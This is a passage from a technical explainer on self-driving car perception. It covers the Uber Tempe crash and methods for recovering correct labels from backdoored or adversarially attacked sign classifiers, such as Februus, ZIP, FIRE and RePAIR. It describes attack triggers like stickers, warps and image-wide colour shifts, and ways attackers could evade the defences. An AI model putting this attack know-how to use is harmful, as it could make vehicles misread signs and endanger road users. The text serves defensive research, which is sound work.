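The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its class. It generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow the lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's previous positions, and so discarded the evidence that the woman was crossing the road.

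When the software declared an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The software was also designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether, and by the end of the delay it no longer could. The human operator was supposed to intervene but had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

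Much gentler braking would have been enough a few seconds earlier. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres from her and travelling at 72 km/h. It could have stopped in time by slowing at 2.7 metres per second squared, slightly less than the gentle braking in the earlier stop-sign example. The software had the sensor data but kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's way.

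A correct label alone might not have solved this. "Bicycle" was close to the truth, but it led the software to predict that she would travel along the lane. The software also didn't assign an explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It might have predicted that she would cross if it had classified her continuously as a pedestrian, but it never did. She was moving across the road at walking pace, so a straight line through her successive positions would probably have led into the car's lane, whatever her label.

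The coarse label "other" made things worse because the designers had wrongly assumed that any object with that label would stay still. If a car can't classify a moving object, the safer assumption is that the object will keep moving and perhaps change direction.

After the collision, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It also removed the one-second delay. In the company's simulation of the same events, the new software classified the pedestrian correctly from 88 metres away, started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her. Since Uber made the changes after studying this collision, the simulation is weak evidence of how they would work in other situations.

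The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which was switched off while Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo's system also recognises pedestrians, so it didn't test braking without a class. The results do suggest that a second system with its own sensors and brakes could have saved the pedestrian's life. The NTSB found causes beyond the software, and criticised Uber's supervision of its operators and its safety culture.

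### Earlier frames, other sensors and maps

A doubtful label can be replaced by other evidence, such as the positions that Uber's software discarded, or by earlier labels. If a car has read a sign as "stop" in several images and then flags the next image, it can keep the earlier label, because a fixed sign doesn't change as the car approaches. An earlier reading of "green" soon becomes useless because traffic lights change.

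Combining frames works well when their errors are unrelated. If each frame has a 30% chance of a wrong label, a majority vote over 15 frames would be wrong only about 5% of the time. But a sticker that triggers a backdoor may work in all 15, making the vote unanimously wrong. The car then has to rely on frames taken from further away, in which the sticker may be too small to have an effect, or on evidence that doesn't come from the camera.

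Adding a second kind of sensor makes an attack harder. Evtimov and colleagues describe work on objects that mislead networks that use lidar, but note that these objects are more conspicuous and harder to make than a printed sticker. They expect that combining very different types of input would make attacks even harder.

However, they also found that vulnerabilities in deployed systems often came from the code that combined several models' outputs. The Tempe crash shows how this can happen by accident. Radar detected the pedestrian first and estimated her speed. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object and lost the speed estimate.

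Lidar can't read the paint on a sign, so the best substitute for a suspect sign label is often a map. Uber's software worked only on roads the company had already mapped, and the maps included signs, traffic signals, kerbs and lane markings. Suppose a car flags a sign where its map shows a stop sign, and the map is right at 99 such places out of 100. Even with the motorway costs, stopping has an expected cost of 0.01 × 60 = 0.6, compared with 15 for the fallback and 99 for driving on. Putting a sticker on a sign doesn't change the map, although a hacker might be able to change it.

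If the camera detects a stop sign that isn't on the map, the sign could be temporary or a projected image, so always trusting the map would be dangerous at roadworks. Maps also can't provide the current colour of a traffic light, which Uber's vehicle detected with a forward-facing camera.

### Logical rules between outputs

Designers can also write rules that the outputs must satisfy. For example, a rule can forbid the outputs "drive forward" and "stop" at the same time. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether such rules protect against backdoors, using a neuro-symbolic system, which combines a neural network with explicit logic.

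In their driving test, Corallo and colleagues used a network that estimated 21 yes-or-no facts about a traffic scene. Fixed rules then turned these facts into some combination of four actions: forward, stop, left and right. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network with the same visual part to choose the actions directly. An attacker added a trigger to 10% of the training images and changed their labels. The researchers tried four types of trigger, from a small patch to an almost invisible warping of the image, and repeated each experiment five times. They measured how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen output on scenes that the system had handled correctly without it.

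| Attacker's chosen output | Success without rules | Success with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and stop together | 42–99.7% | 0% |
| Forward | 51–98% | 59–97% |
| Stop | 52–98% | 48–98% |
| No action | 53–99.6% | 47–99% |

The rules completely blocked the contradictory command but barely limited attacks aimed at a legitimate one. The network had still learned to react to the trigger. To produce a legitimate command, the trigger only had to make the network report facts from which the rules would derive that command. For example, the rules would derive "forward" from a false report that the road was clear.

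The 0% means only that the system never gave the contradictory command. An attack that produced some other wrong action wouldn't count as a success. In a separate test in which any wrong answer counted, the small patch succeeded 96% of the time with the rules and 95% without them.

Rules worked much better when the attacker couldn't alter part of the evidence. In another task, the system read a handwritten digit and added it to a number it received separately. To force the answer 13, the attacker would need the digit to be read as 5 when the other number was 8, but as 6 when it was 7. A trigger that always produces the same digit can give 13 for only one of the ten possible numbers. The three triggers that worked on the ordinary network succeeded between 84% and 99.9% of the time there, but at most about 10% of the time with the rules.

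The protection disappeared when the attacker's chosen answer was consistent with every number. When the attacker wanted a product of 0, the small patch succeeded 99.9% of the time despite the rules, because zero times any number is zero. In the addition task, the patch still succeeded 93% of the time when the attacker would accept any wrong sum.

In the driving test, all 21 facts came from the same image, so one trigger could change them all. A map could serve the same purpose as the separate number. A rule that rejects the reading "speed limit" wherever the map records a stop sign would limit a sticker's effect there. Corallo and colleagues propose adding this kind of trusted context in future work, but they haven't tested it on driving.

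### Signs and signals that shape can't replace

Detecting shape and position is enough to avoid hitting a signpost, but not to obey the sign. A lidar detects the same disc on the same pole whether the speed limit is 30 or 80, and the same traffic light shape whether the light is red or green.

A few signs are partial exceptions because road authorities gave them a distinctive outline. A Post-it in the middle of a stop sign doesn't change its eight-sided shape, so software that checks the outline could overrule a "speed limit" label. An attacker could respond by covering the corners.

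Detecting other vehicles doesn't make up for an unreadable no-entry sign, because an empty one-way street has no obstacle to detect until somebody drives towards the car.

A prediction set is more useful in these cases, as long as one action is acceptable for every label in it. If the set is {30, 80}, the car can drive at 30. If it is {no entry, speed limit}, the car can take another street. If it is {red, green}, the car can wait, though not for long if the light is green and there is traffic behind. No such action exists for {turn left only, turn right only}. Either turn disobeys one of the signs, going straight disobeys both, and stopping only postpones the choice. The car needs the label itself unless a map or an earlier image shows which sign it is.

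## Recovering the label when an input carries a hidden trigger

If a car needs the label itself, recovering it from a sign with a trigger sticker is at least plausible, because most of the sign is still visible and the network still classifies ordinary signs well. A corrector can repair either the image before the network classifies it or the numbers the network computes from the image.

### Cutting out the trigger and repainting the sign

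Februus, the system that Doan and colleagues built for time-bound decisions, repairs the image:

1. Run the classifier and note the label it chooses.
2. Find the part of the image that contributed most to that label.
3. Cover that part with a plain box.
4. Have a second network paint over the box with what was probably behind it.
5. Run the classifier again on the repainted image and return the new label.

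The second step uses a method called GradCAM. The later layers of an image network produce feature maps, which are grids of numbers that show where in the image the network found a particular pattern. GradCAM gives each map a weight, based on how strongly the score of the chosen label responds to small changes in that map. At each position, it adds up the weighted values and replaces a negative total with zero:

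heat = max(0, *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …)

Here *a*₁ is the first map's value at that position and *w*₁ is its weight. If one map has a value of 2 and a weight of 0.4, and another has a value of 1 and a weight of −0.1, the heat is 0.7.

A trigger that makes a classifier read every sign as a speed limit has to outweigh everything else in the picture, so it is usually the area that most influences the prediction. Februus uses that influence to find the trigger and cut it out. Doan and colleagues set the size of the cut as large as they could while losing less than 2% accuracy on their own test images.

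Cutting alone lowered accuracy by as much as 10%, so the repainting is necessary. Doan and colleagues trained the painting network on ordinary photographs with grey boxes at random positions. They trained two other networks to distinguish its output from real photographs, one using the whole image and the other using the repainted patch. The training doesn't require labels, so a car maker could use any large collection of road photographs.

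On the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a collection of small photographs of 43 types of sign, a Post-it trigger fooled the unprotected network every time. With Februus, the network never produced the attacker's label and classified 96.64% of the triggered signs correctly. A network without a backdoor scored 96.60% on ordinary signs. On a Belgian collection with larger images, accuracy on triggered signs with Februus was 96.98%. *Mask and Restore* (2023) tested Februus separately and reports that it repaired triggered images successfully, but points out that it needs access to the network's internals.

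Februus needs neither a detector nor earlier examples of the attack, so it works as well on the first stickered sign as on the hundredth. Running it on every image reduces accuracy on ordinary signs, because the area that most influences the prediction is then part of the sign itself. Accuracy on ordinary German signs fell from 96.78% to 95.13%, or about 17 more errors per 1,000 signs. A detector that passed only suspicious images to Februus would avoid most of those errors.

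Larger triggers are harder to repair. When the Post-it covered a quarter of the image, the attacker's label appeared only 1.93% of the time after Februus repainted the area, but accuracy on poisoned images fell to 80.61% because the repainting hid too much of the sign. A low attack success rate isn't enough for a car that needs the label, since nearly one sign in five still received a wrong one.

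A trigger that works only on certain classes is also a problem. In a face-recognition test with 170 people, Doan and colleagues planted a backdoor meant to work only when one of 50 chosen people wore the trigger. The attack succeeded 97.95% of the time without Februus and 15.24% with it. An attacker could plant a similar backdoor in a sign classifier, with a trigger that works only on stop signs.

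Doan and colleagues also tried to train networks that would hide the trigger from GradCAM. The more heavily they penalised heat on the trigger, the less reliable the attack became, and the network's confidence in its labels dropped below 20%, which a defender might notice. They concede that an attacker who accepts these drawbacks could still evade the removal step. All their triggers were digital additions to existing images, so the tests don't cover glare, shadows or a sticker seen at an angle.

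### Masking pixels learned from earlier attacks

A simpler method covers the trigger and leaves it covered. *AntidoteRT* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) starts with a set of test images that includes some triggered ones with known true labels. It searches for patterns in the network's internal values that occur when the network mislabels an image. It then averages the heatmaps of the images that fit such a pattern, subtracts the average heatmap of correctly classified images, and lists the pixels with the largest differences. When a new image fits the pattern, *AntidoteRT* sets those pixels to a neutral colour and runs the classifier again.

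On GTSRB, this method detected 95.4% of triggered signs and correctly labelled 93.5% when it used a quarter of the available triggered images for preparation. With 1% of the images, it detected 91.8% but correctly labelled only 70.6%. The trigger was always a white square in the bottom right corner. The list of pixels comes from earlier images, so a sticker in another position would presumably fall outside the mask. Februus instead looks for the hottest area in each new image.

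Usman and colleagues also report that masking failed against DFST, a trigger that gives the whole image the colours of a sunset. When they used it to attack a CIFAR-10 classifier, their software detected 88% of the triggered images, but masking recovered the true label for only 4.6%. Because the trigger is spread over the whole image, masking a few pixels leaves most of it in place, and masking enough pixels to remove it would also remove the object.

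Februus has the same limitation, and repainting doesn't help when no untouched part of the image remains to paint from. Ahlers and colleagues exclude another cut-and-restore method, from *Mask and Restore*, because it was designed for triggers in one place, and they cite evidence that it fails on image-wide ones.

As a substitute, Usman and colleagues tried to guess the label of each sunset image from the network's internal values. About 20% of the guesses were right. They knew which label the attacker wanted, so a random choice among the other nine would have been right about 11% of the time.

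How much this failure matters for road signs depends on the attacker's access. A sticker changes only the part of the image where it appears. Changing the colours or shape of the whole image would require something like a film over the lens or control of the camera's software. Cutting and repainting is therefore best suited to the stickered stop sign, which is also the example researchers use to argue for label recovery.

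### Blurring and rebuilding the whole image

Zero-shot image purification (ZIP) treats the whole image without trying to locate the trigger. Shi, Du and colleagues designed it for users who can only send images to a classifier and read its answers (*Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, 2023). ZIP first blurs the image and removes its colour to destroy the trigger. It then uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce realistic images by removing noise in many small steps, to create a sharp image consistent with the blurred one. The classifier labels this new image.

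In principle, this method can handle triggers of any size or position, but its results depend heavily on whether the blur removes the trigger. In a test on CIFAR-10, *Lite-BD* (2026) found that ZIP recovered the true label for 83% of images with a slight warp and 72% of those with a faint picture laid over them. It did so for only 2% of images with a small patch, which still produced the attacker's label every time.

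Blurring a yellow square leaves a yellowish smudge that the diffusion model can't distinguish from part of the sign. *BadToken* (2025) similarly found that trigger patterns, especially patches, often reappeared after purification in a model that describes pictures in words. *BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failures to its use of the same treatment for every trigger.

ZIP and Februus have nearly opposite strengths, at least in these tests. But Ahlers and colleagues also tested ZIP on CIFAR-10 and got a different ranking. With one of their networks, ZIP recovered 27% of labels for patches, 45% for the overlaid picture and only 34% for the warp. The trigger size, amount of blur and network may differ between the two tests, so no single figure describes how well ZIP works. All of these papers also present rival methods, so their authors had little reason to tune ZIP carefully.

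SampDetox tries to handle both faint and visible triggers. According to *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), it adds light noise everywhere to suppress faint triggers and heavy noise where it finds a visible one, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. In the *Lite-BD* test, it still recovered only 3% of labels on images with a patch.

### Subtracting the trigger inside the network

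A corrector with access to the network can change the network's activations instead of the image. Activations are the numbers each layer computes from an image and passes to the next layer. Just as two numbers locate a point on a plane, thousands of numbers locate a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a trigger moves every image's point by about the same distance in the same direction, subtracting that movement should put the point back.

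Ahlers and colleagues base their corrector, FIRE, on this idea. Before use, the defender runs 100 ordinary images through the network and records their average activations, *m*₀, at several layers. FIRE then does the following for each flagged image:

1. Record the label that the network gives the image.
2. Make a copy with blur and altered colours.
3. At the first chosen layer, update two running averages, *m*₁ for all the flagged images so far and *m*₂ for their altered copies. Both include the current image.
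4. Estimate the trigger's direction, *b*.
5. Subtract *b* from the image's activations and run the remaining layers.
6. If the label has changed, return the new label and stop. Otherwise, repeat from step 3 at the next layer.

If no layer changes the label, FIRE returns the original one. The direction combines two estimates:

*b* = *λ*(*m*₁ − *m*₀) + (1 − *λ*)(*m*₁ − *m*₂)

The first bracket compares flagged images with ordinary ones. The flagged images show different things but share a trigger, so averaging many of them should cancel out everything except the trigger. The second bracket relies on earlier research showing that blurring and similar changes damage a trigger's effect more than the real content, so the difference between an image and its altered copy should consist mostly of the trigger. Ahlers and colleagues set *λ* to 0.5, which gives the two estimates equal weight.

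FIRE takes any change in the label as a sign of success and stops at the first layer that produces one, but the new label may be wrong. If the input was flagged by mistake and its original label was correct, any change is an error.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a network has only one suitable layer, and that layer produces two numbers. An ordinary stop sign gives (1, 1) and an ordinary speed-limit sign gives (5, 1). The remaining layers add them and output "speed limit" if the total is over 3.5, and "stop" otherwise. The average for an equal mix of ordinary signs, *m*₀, is (3, 1).

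The trigger adds 4 to the second number. A stop sign with a sticker therefore gives (1, 5), which adds up to 6, and the network classifies it as "speed limit". Blurring halves the trigger's effect, so the blurred copy gives (1, 3).

If this is the first flagged sign, *m*₁ is (1, 5) and *m*₂ is (1, 3). The two estimates of the trigger are

(1, 5) − (3, 1) = (−2, 4) and (1, 5) − (1, 3) = (0, 2).

Their average, *b*, is (−1, 3). Subtracting it from (1, 5) gives (2, 2), whose entries sum to 4. The answer is still "speed limit", so the correction fails.

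Now suppose the car has recorded many flagged signs, half of them stop signs and half speed-limit signs. Their average is (3, 5), and the average of their altered copies is (3, 3). The first estimate is now (0, 4), which is exactly right, and the second is (0, 2), so *b* is (0, 3). Subtracting this from the stickered stop sign gives (1, 2), whose entries add up to 3, and the network outputs "stop".

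The improvement came from the variety of the flagged signs, not their number. If every flagged sign had been a stop sign, *m*₁ would have stayed at (1, 5) and *b* at (−1, 3). The thousandth correction would have failed like the first, because the estimate would still not have separated having a sticker from being a stop sign. An attacker who wants cars to miss stop signs has little reason to put stickers on anything else, so in practice the flagged signs may all be stop signs.

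### Results when the trigger is known

Ahlers and colleagues first tested whether a usable direction exists. They took 100 images, added the trigger to a copy of each, and averaged the differences between the pairs. This measures the trigger's effect without the confusion in the example above. They repeated the test in 21 settings, using seven attacks on each of three combinations of network and dataset, two with CIFAR-10 and one with GTSRB.

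In 10 of the 21, the best layer gave a poisoned accuracy within one percentage point of the network's accuracy on ordinary images. The largest gap was 13.4 points. The best layer depended on the attack. For a slight warp on CIFAR-10, subtracting the direction at the first, second, and third layers tested gave poisoned accuracies of 13%, 7%, and 90%, respectively.

These results support the idea that many triggers shift activations in a consistent way, but a car couldn't reproduce them on the road. It would have neither pairs of images with and without the trigger nor the true labels that the experimenters used to choose the best layer.

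### The first flagged input

The more realistic test uses a stream of flagged images with an unknown trigger. FIRE starts with only the 100 ordinary images and updates its estimate as flagged ones arrive. The table gives poisoned accuracy, in percent, for German traffic signs. It includes ShrinkPad, a very simple method that shrinks the image and adds a border, which changes the trigger's size and position.

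| Attack | ZIP | ShrinkPad | FIRE, first input | FIRE, tenth input | FIRE, known trigger and best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 6.3 | 27.1 | 76.5 | 87.0 | 96.5 |
| Blended (faint picture over the image) | 31.3 | 4.1 | 34.6 | 61.9 | 95.6 |
| Blind (backdoor planted through training code) | 27.7 | 33.7 | 21.9 | 49.0 | 57.0 |
| BPP (fewer shades of colour) | 69.9 | 28.2 | 85.3 | 82.7 | 85.0 |
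| FTrojan (change to the image's frequencies) | 67.6 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 97.9 |
| InputAware (different pattern for each image) | 50.4 | 58.5 | 71.2 | 61.9 | 84.1 |
| WaNet (slight warp) | 31.3 | 41.7 | 20.3 | 42.3 | 96.1 |

FIRE outperformed ZIP in all 21 settings by the tenth flagged input, but in only nine on the first. The first result is the one that matters for a car that encounters a single stickered sign. First-input accuracy ranged from 20.3% to 85.3% on traffic signs and from 3.8% to 29.4% on CIFAR-10, where guessing randomly among the ten labels would be right 10% of the time.

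The formula explains much of this weakness. For the first flagged image, *m*₁ is simply that image's own activations. They cancel out of the calculation, and the repaired activations are

*λm*₀ + (1 − *λ*) × (activations of the altered copy).

With *λ* at 0.5, this is the point halfway between an average ordinary image and the blurred copy, which is (2, 2) in the example. FIRE hasn't yet subtracted a trigger. Its only information about the sign comes from the blurred copy, and mixing in the average image dilutes that by half.

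Ahlers and colleagues describe an extreme case of the same problem in a version of FIRE that uses no altered copies. That version moves the first flagged image exactly to the average of the ordinary images, whatever the flagged image shows. In the Blind attack on CIFAR-10, the network happened to give this average the attacker's label, so the first correction was never right.

If the result on the first input depends entirely on the altered copy, a better alteration should help more than a better estimate of the direction. ShrinkPad's results are consistent with this. It beat FIRE on the first input in 17 of the 21 settings, including all 14 with CIFAR-10, but in only two settings by the tenth input. Ahlers and colleagues also tested a combination in which ShrinkPad makes the altered copies and FIRE doesn't use the ordinary average. On the first input, the combination is exactly as accurate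 as ShrinkPad, and for six of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10 it improved as more flagged images arrived. It would be a good starting point for a car maker that wanted to use FIRE.

In separate tests in *Lite-BD*, however, ShrinkPad reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from about 95% to about 70%. It would therefore be a poor choice to pair with a detector that wrongly flags many such images.

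More flagged inputs didn't always help FIRE either. On traffic signs, its accuracy against BPP, FTrojan and InputAware fell between the first and tenth inputs, by more than nine points for InputAware. InputAware changes its pattern to suit each image, so an average over several images may be a poor match for the current image's pattern. That wouldn't explain the smaller falls for the other two attacks.

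The Blind attack on traffic signs is a special case because the backdoored network never learned its task properly. Without any defence, it classified only 57.3% of ordinary signs and 41.2% of triggered ones correctly. Both correctors initially lowered accuracy on triggered signs, ZIP to 27.7% and FIRE to 21.9%. Ahlers and colleagues acknowledge that the training failed, so these results are weak evidence about working networks. They do show that a corrector can lower accuracy when the trigger often has no effect, because many of the labels it changes were already right.

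The choice of layer may explain part of the gap between these results and those with a known trigger. For WaNet on traffic signs with a known trigger, the third layer gave 96.1% and the first gave 26.8%. The running version of FIRE starts at the first layer and accepts any change there. Its poisoned accuracy was only 42.3% by the tenth input.

Even the better results would often be too low to act on. With the costs in the earlier town example, a car should drive past a sign that a corrector has relabelled "speed limit" only if that label is right more than about 91% of the time. Among the traffic-sign results for an unknown trigger, only ShrinkPad's 91.7% for FTrojan reached that level, and the comparison is rough because the table averages over all types of sign. Februus reached 96.64%, but with a different network and only against a patch trigger. Ahlers and colleagues didn't test Februus,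 which they list among the methods that require training extra components. That requirement might not be a problem for a car maker with millions of road photographs.

### Ten images of the same sign

A car's camera records ten images of a stop sign within a few metres of travel, but FIRE may still not reach its tenth-input accuracy before the car has to brake. All ten images show the same sign, so the average can't separate the sign from the sticker, as in the two-dimensional example, and the repaired activations may hardly improve.

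Ahlers and colleagues test on collections of separate images and report no tests on repeated views of one object. Such a test would be easy to run on video and far more relevant to driving. Changes in distance and lighting might make the frames different enough to help a little, but every frame would still show a stop sign.

A company with many cars could solve part of the problem by combining flagged images from the whole fleet. If the cars run the same network, they can share the running averages, and only the first few cars to meet an attack would rely on a poor estimate. This works best if the attacker uses the same trigger on several kinds of sign. Two triggers with different target labels would need separate directions, a case that Ahlers and colleagues leave for future work. With shared averages, anyone who can get misleading images flagged can also disturb the correction in every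 car.

### How far the car travels during a correction

FIRE took between 11.5 and 26.2 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia A100, a powerful data-centre processor. A car at 50 km/h travels between 16 and 36 centimetres in that time. ZIP took 1.4 to 1.5 seconds on the same processor, during which the car would travel roughly 20 metres. FIRE also needs about a fifth of a second to compute the averages for ordinary images, but it can do this before the trip.

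The other fast methods cause similarly short delays. ShrinkPad took 3 to 5 milliseconds on the A100. Februus took about 8 milliseconds per traffic sign on a desktop graphics card, during which the car would travel 11 centimetres. AntidoteRT added about 70 milliseconds, or just under a metre of travel. Doan and colleagues cite about 100 milliseconds as an acceptable delay for self-driving software.

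Of the methods with reported times, only ZIP is too slow for the stop sign in the earlier example. A car's own computer is probably slower than an A100 and also runs other tasks. Even if FIRE took ten times as long on that computer, the car would travel less than 4 metres in that time. The total time also includes finding the sign in the camera image and running the detector, which these measurements leave out.

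A slow method could still be useful to a car that has already stopped. If a car halts because it can't read a sign at a junction, the extra second and a half for ZIP is short compared with the wait for a remote assistant. The car would still need a way to judge whether the result was good enough to act on, because none of these correctors outputs an estimate of how likely its label is to be right.

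### Labels from early layers and permanent repairs

Orion, which Huang, Wang and colleagues published in 2023, adds small classifiers, known as early exits, that produce labels from the activations at earlier layers. If the early exits output "stop" and the full network outputs "speed limit", the disagreement suggests that the input contains a trigger and that the true class is "stop". Orion doesn't use a running average, so it can answer without first seeing a series of flagged signs. However, the defender has to train the additional classifiers, and a label based on early layers is generally less accurate than one from the whole network.

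TTBD (test-time backdoor defence) permanently changes the network. It uses a batch of flagged inputs to identify the neurons that respond to the trigger, then removes them, so later inputs need no correction of their own. This suits a fleet because the company can repair and test one copy of the network before sending it to the cars. The repair doesn't help the car that provides the first flagged input. Changing the network can also introduce new errors on ordinary signs, which is a reason to test it before use and not to let cars repair themselves on the road.

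### Restoring objects in a labelled scene

Some driving software labels every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on, a task called semantic segmentation. A backdoor can make this software label a car's pixels as road, so that the car disappears from the output. *RePAIR* (Brosch and Maag, 2026) describes the effect as moving probability from the true class to the attacker's class. If a pixel has a probability of 0.80 for car and 0.10 for road, moving 0.35 makes the two equal, and moving any more changes the pixel's label to road.

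RePAIR relies on the network's earlier activations, which may still contain evidence of a car when the last stage outputs "road". It first uses unlabelled images, some of which may contain the trigger, to identify the class the attack hides and the class it substitutes. It then selects reference images that pass several safety checks. In each new image, it looks for pixels where the final label conflicts with the earlier evidence. It moves their activations towards those of real cars in the reference images and reruns the rest of the network. FIRE instead subtracts the same estimated direction from the activations of the whole image.

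Brosch and Maag tested eight attacks on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. With one network, the repair reduced the share of attacked pixels that received the attacker's label from 61–97% to 0.5–7.9%. With another, the share after the repair was at most 0.54%. The repair worked less well on a collection of more general photographs, where one attack still succeeded on 19.7% of pixels.

As with the large stickers in the Februus tests, stopping the attacker's label doesn't guarantee the right one. If the network now labels a car as a building instead of road, a vehicle would probably avoid it, but the vehicle's software might not expect the car to move. Brosch and Maag don't report how many attacked pixels regained their true class, because their measure of overall accuracy on triggered images leaves those pixels out. They also don't report how long a repair takes, so it isn't clear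 whether the method is fast enough for a moving car.

RePAIR can also abstain from making repairs. It leaves the network's labels unchanged if fewer than 24 reference images pass the safety checks or if the images cover too few classes. This avoids damaging an ordinary image on weak evidence. In a real attack, though, the hidden car stays labelled as road, so a vehicle using RePAIR would need to detect when the repair is inactive and rely on its other sensors.

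## Recovering the label of an adversarial example, and whether detection is any easier

An adversarial example has no planted reaction for a corrector to cut out or subtract, and the attacker usually computes a new alteration for every image. But attackers try to keep the alteration small, so the altered image stays close to images that the network classifies correctly. Morimoto and colleagues, who argued that a car can neither ignore an attacked sign nor stop at every one, designed their corrector to exploit this closeness.

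### Attacking the image a second time

A classifier divides all possible images into regions with different labels, and the border between two regions is a decision boundary. To get a stop sign labelled as a speed limit, an attacker has to alter the image enough to cross a boundary. An attacker who wants the change to stay invisible will stop soon after crossing it. Morimoto and colleagues therefore try to recover the true label by attacking the altered image again. Without knowing the true label, they push the image away from the network's current, wrong label until the network outputs a different one, which they return as the answer.

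The push relies on the network's loss, a penalty that is higher the less confident the network is in a given label. The gradient of the loss shows how the penalty responds to a small change in each pixel. The simplest version of the method changes every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the loss for the current label:

*x*′ = *x*ₐ + *η* × sign(∇*L*(*x*ₐ, *y*ₐ))

Here *x*ₐ is the flagged image, *y*ₐ is its current label and ∇*L* is the gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, +1 or −1. The amount *η* grows from zero in steps of 0.001 until the label changes. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard attack, used here to move the image away from the label the attacker caused. Morimoto and colleagues also tried BIM, which recalculates the gradient after every step, and DeepFool, which estimates where the nearest decision boundary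 is and moves the image straight towards it.

Suppose a classifier uses only two pixels, with brightnesses *p* and *q*, and outputs "stop" if 2*p* + *q* is over 1.3 and "speed limit" otherwise. For a stop sign with brightnesses of 0.50 and 0.40, 2*p* + *q* is 1.40, so the classifier labels it correctly. An attacker darkens both pixels by 0.04, which lowers 2*p* + *q* to 1.28 and changes the label to "speed limit".

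The corrector receives only the altered image, (0.46, 0.36), and its wrong label. Brightening either pixel makes the classifier less confident in "speed limit", so the sign is +1 for both. Each step adds 0.001 to both pixels and 0.003 to the total. After seven steps the total is 1.301 and the label changes back to "stop", although the corrector has reversed less than a fifth of the attacker's change.

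When there are only two labels, changing a wrong label always gives the right one. The mathematical argument for the method assumes that real cases are nearly as simple. It requires the image to lie just past the boundary of its true class, the scores for all labels except the true and predicted ones to be low, and the network to behave almost linearly near the image.

### Results when any wrong label will do

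Morimoto and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with seven attacks. For each combination of dataset and attack, they selected 1,000 images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The second attack recovered between 91.1% and 100% of the correct labels. It worked about as well when it used a different method from the attacker's. In a similar test on recordings of ten voice commands, it recovered at least 97.9% of the labels for each of the five attacks.

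Because of how they selected the images, these success rates measure only the correction step and exclude images that the network would have misclassified anyway.

The lowest results mostly came from LocalSearch, which alters a few pixels at a time and doesn't use the gradient. On CIFAR-10, it changed images by 5.76 on average, measured as the combined length of the changes to all pixels. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which searches for the smallest change that works, averaged 0.16. Yet correcting the LocalSearch examples with BIM took an average change of only 0.03.

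The correction also worked without reversing the attack. On the same LocalSearch images, it moved almost at right angles to the attacker's change and still recovered 91% of labels. This can happen if the altered image lies in a small region that the classifier mislabels, surrounded by a region it labels correctly, so that most directions out lead to the correct label.

A test with random noise supports this explanation. The experimenters made 25 noisy copies of each altered image and took a majority vote on their labels. If the boundary near the image were flat, about half the copies should land on each side. But with a suitable amount of noise, the vote recovered 98.8% of labels for the BIM attack on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the vote recovered 80% of labels for the same attack at one noise level and 15% at ten times that level. Morimoto and colleagues avoid choosing a noise level because their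 method continues until the label changes.

The most similar earlier method for recovering labels, which Kao and colleagues published in 2022, finds the parts of the image that most influence the prediction and changes or removes them, much as Februus does with triggers. On CIFAR-10 it recovered 58% of labels for FGSM, 62% and 73% for two versions of BIM, and 94% for CW. The second attack recovered at least 99% in all four cases. The gap was smaller on handwritten digits, where the earlier method recovered 89–97% and the second attack at least 99%.

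Morimoto and colleagues took the older method's figures from the paper on that method and couldn't reproduce the exact images and network. Small differences are therefore unreliable, but the mismatch is unlikely to explain a 41-point gap. They suggest that FGSM and BIM may leave images further past the boundary than CW does, which hurt the older method more. JPEG compression, a simple way to remove fine detail, recovered between 0% and 40% of CIFAR-10 labels.

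### Large changes and labels the attacker chooses

In the tests so far, the attacker accepted any wrong label. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label, such as a higher speed limit. Morimoto and colleagues tested targets that the classifier had ranked second to fifth for the original image. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 labels recovered when DeepFool was the second attack. JSMA alters selected pixels, and HopSkipJump uses the classifier's labels but not its scores or gradients.

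| Attack | Target ranked second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.6 | 27.1 | 15.3 | 12.2 |
| BIM | 99.4 | 93.6 | 90.1 | 84.7 |
| CW | 99.7 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 84.5 |
| JSMA | 99.5 | 89.1 | 82.3 | 75.8 |
| HopSkipJump | 99.2 | 92.0 | 88.2 | 82.8 |

FGSM moves the image in a straight line towards the target, and the average change it made to the image grew from 1.06 when the target was the second-ranked label to 9.18 when it was the fifth. BIM adjusts its direction as it goes and needed an average change of only 0.44 for the fifth. The corrector does worst against FGSM, the crudest attack, because FGSM changes the image most.

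One reason for the failures is that another region may lie between the wrong region and the true one. Suppose the "warning" region lies between "stop" and "speed limit", and an attacker pushes an image of a stop sign through "warning" into "speed limit". The corrector pushes the image back out and halts at the first new label, which is "warning". Continuing wouldn't solve the problem, because the corrector has no way to determine which new label is correct. Even when the true region is next to the wrong one, the gradient may point towards a third region.

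Road signs seem likely to produce these difficult cases. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign has a reason to choose which wrong label the classifier gives, and a physical sticker will probably need a larger change than a digital attack on one image. An attacker who knew about the corrector could also push the image further past the decision boundary, though this would make the change more visible. Morimoto and colleagues didn't test such an attacker. The method also depends on a detector, because it mislabels every correctly labelled image sent to it by mistake.

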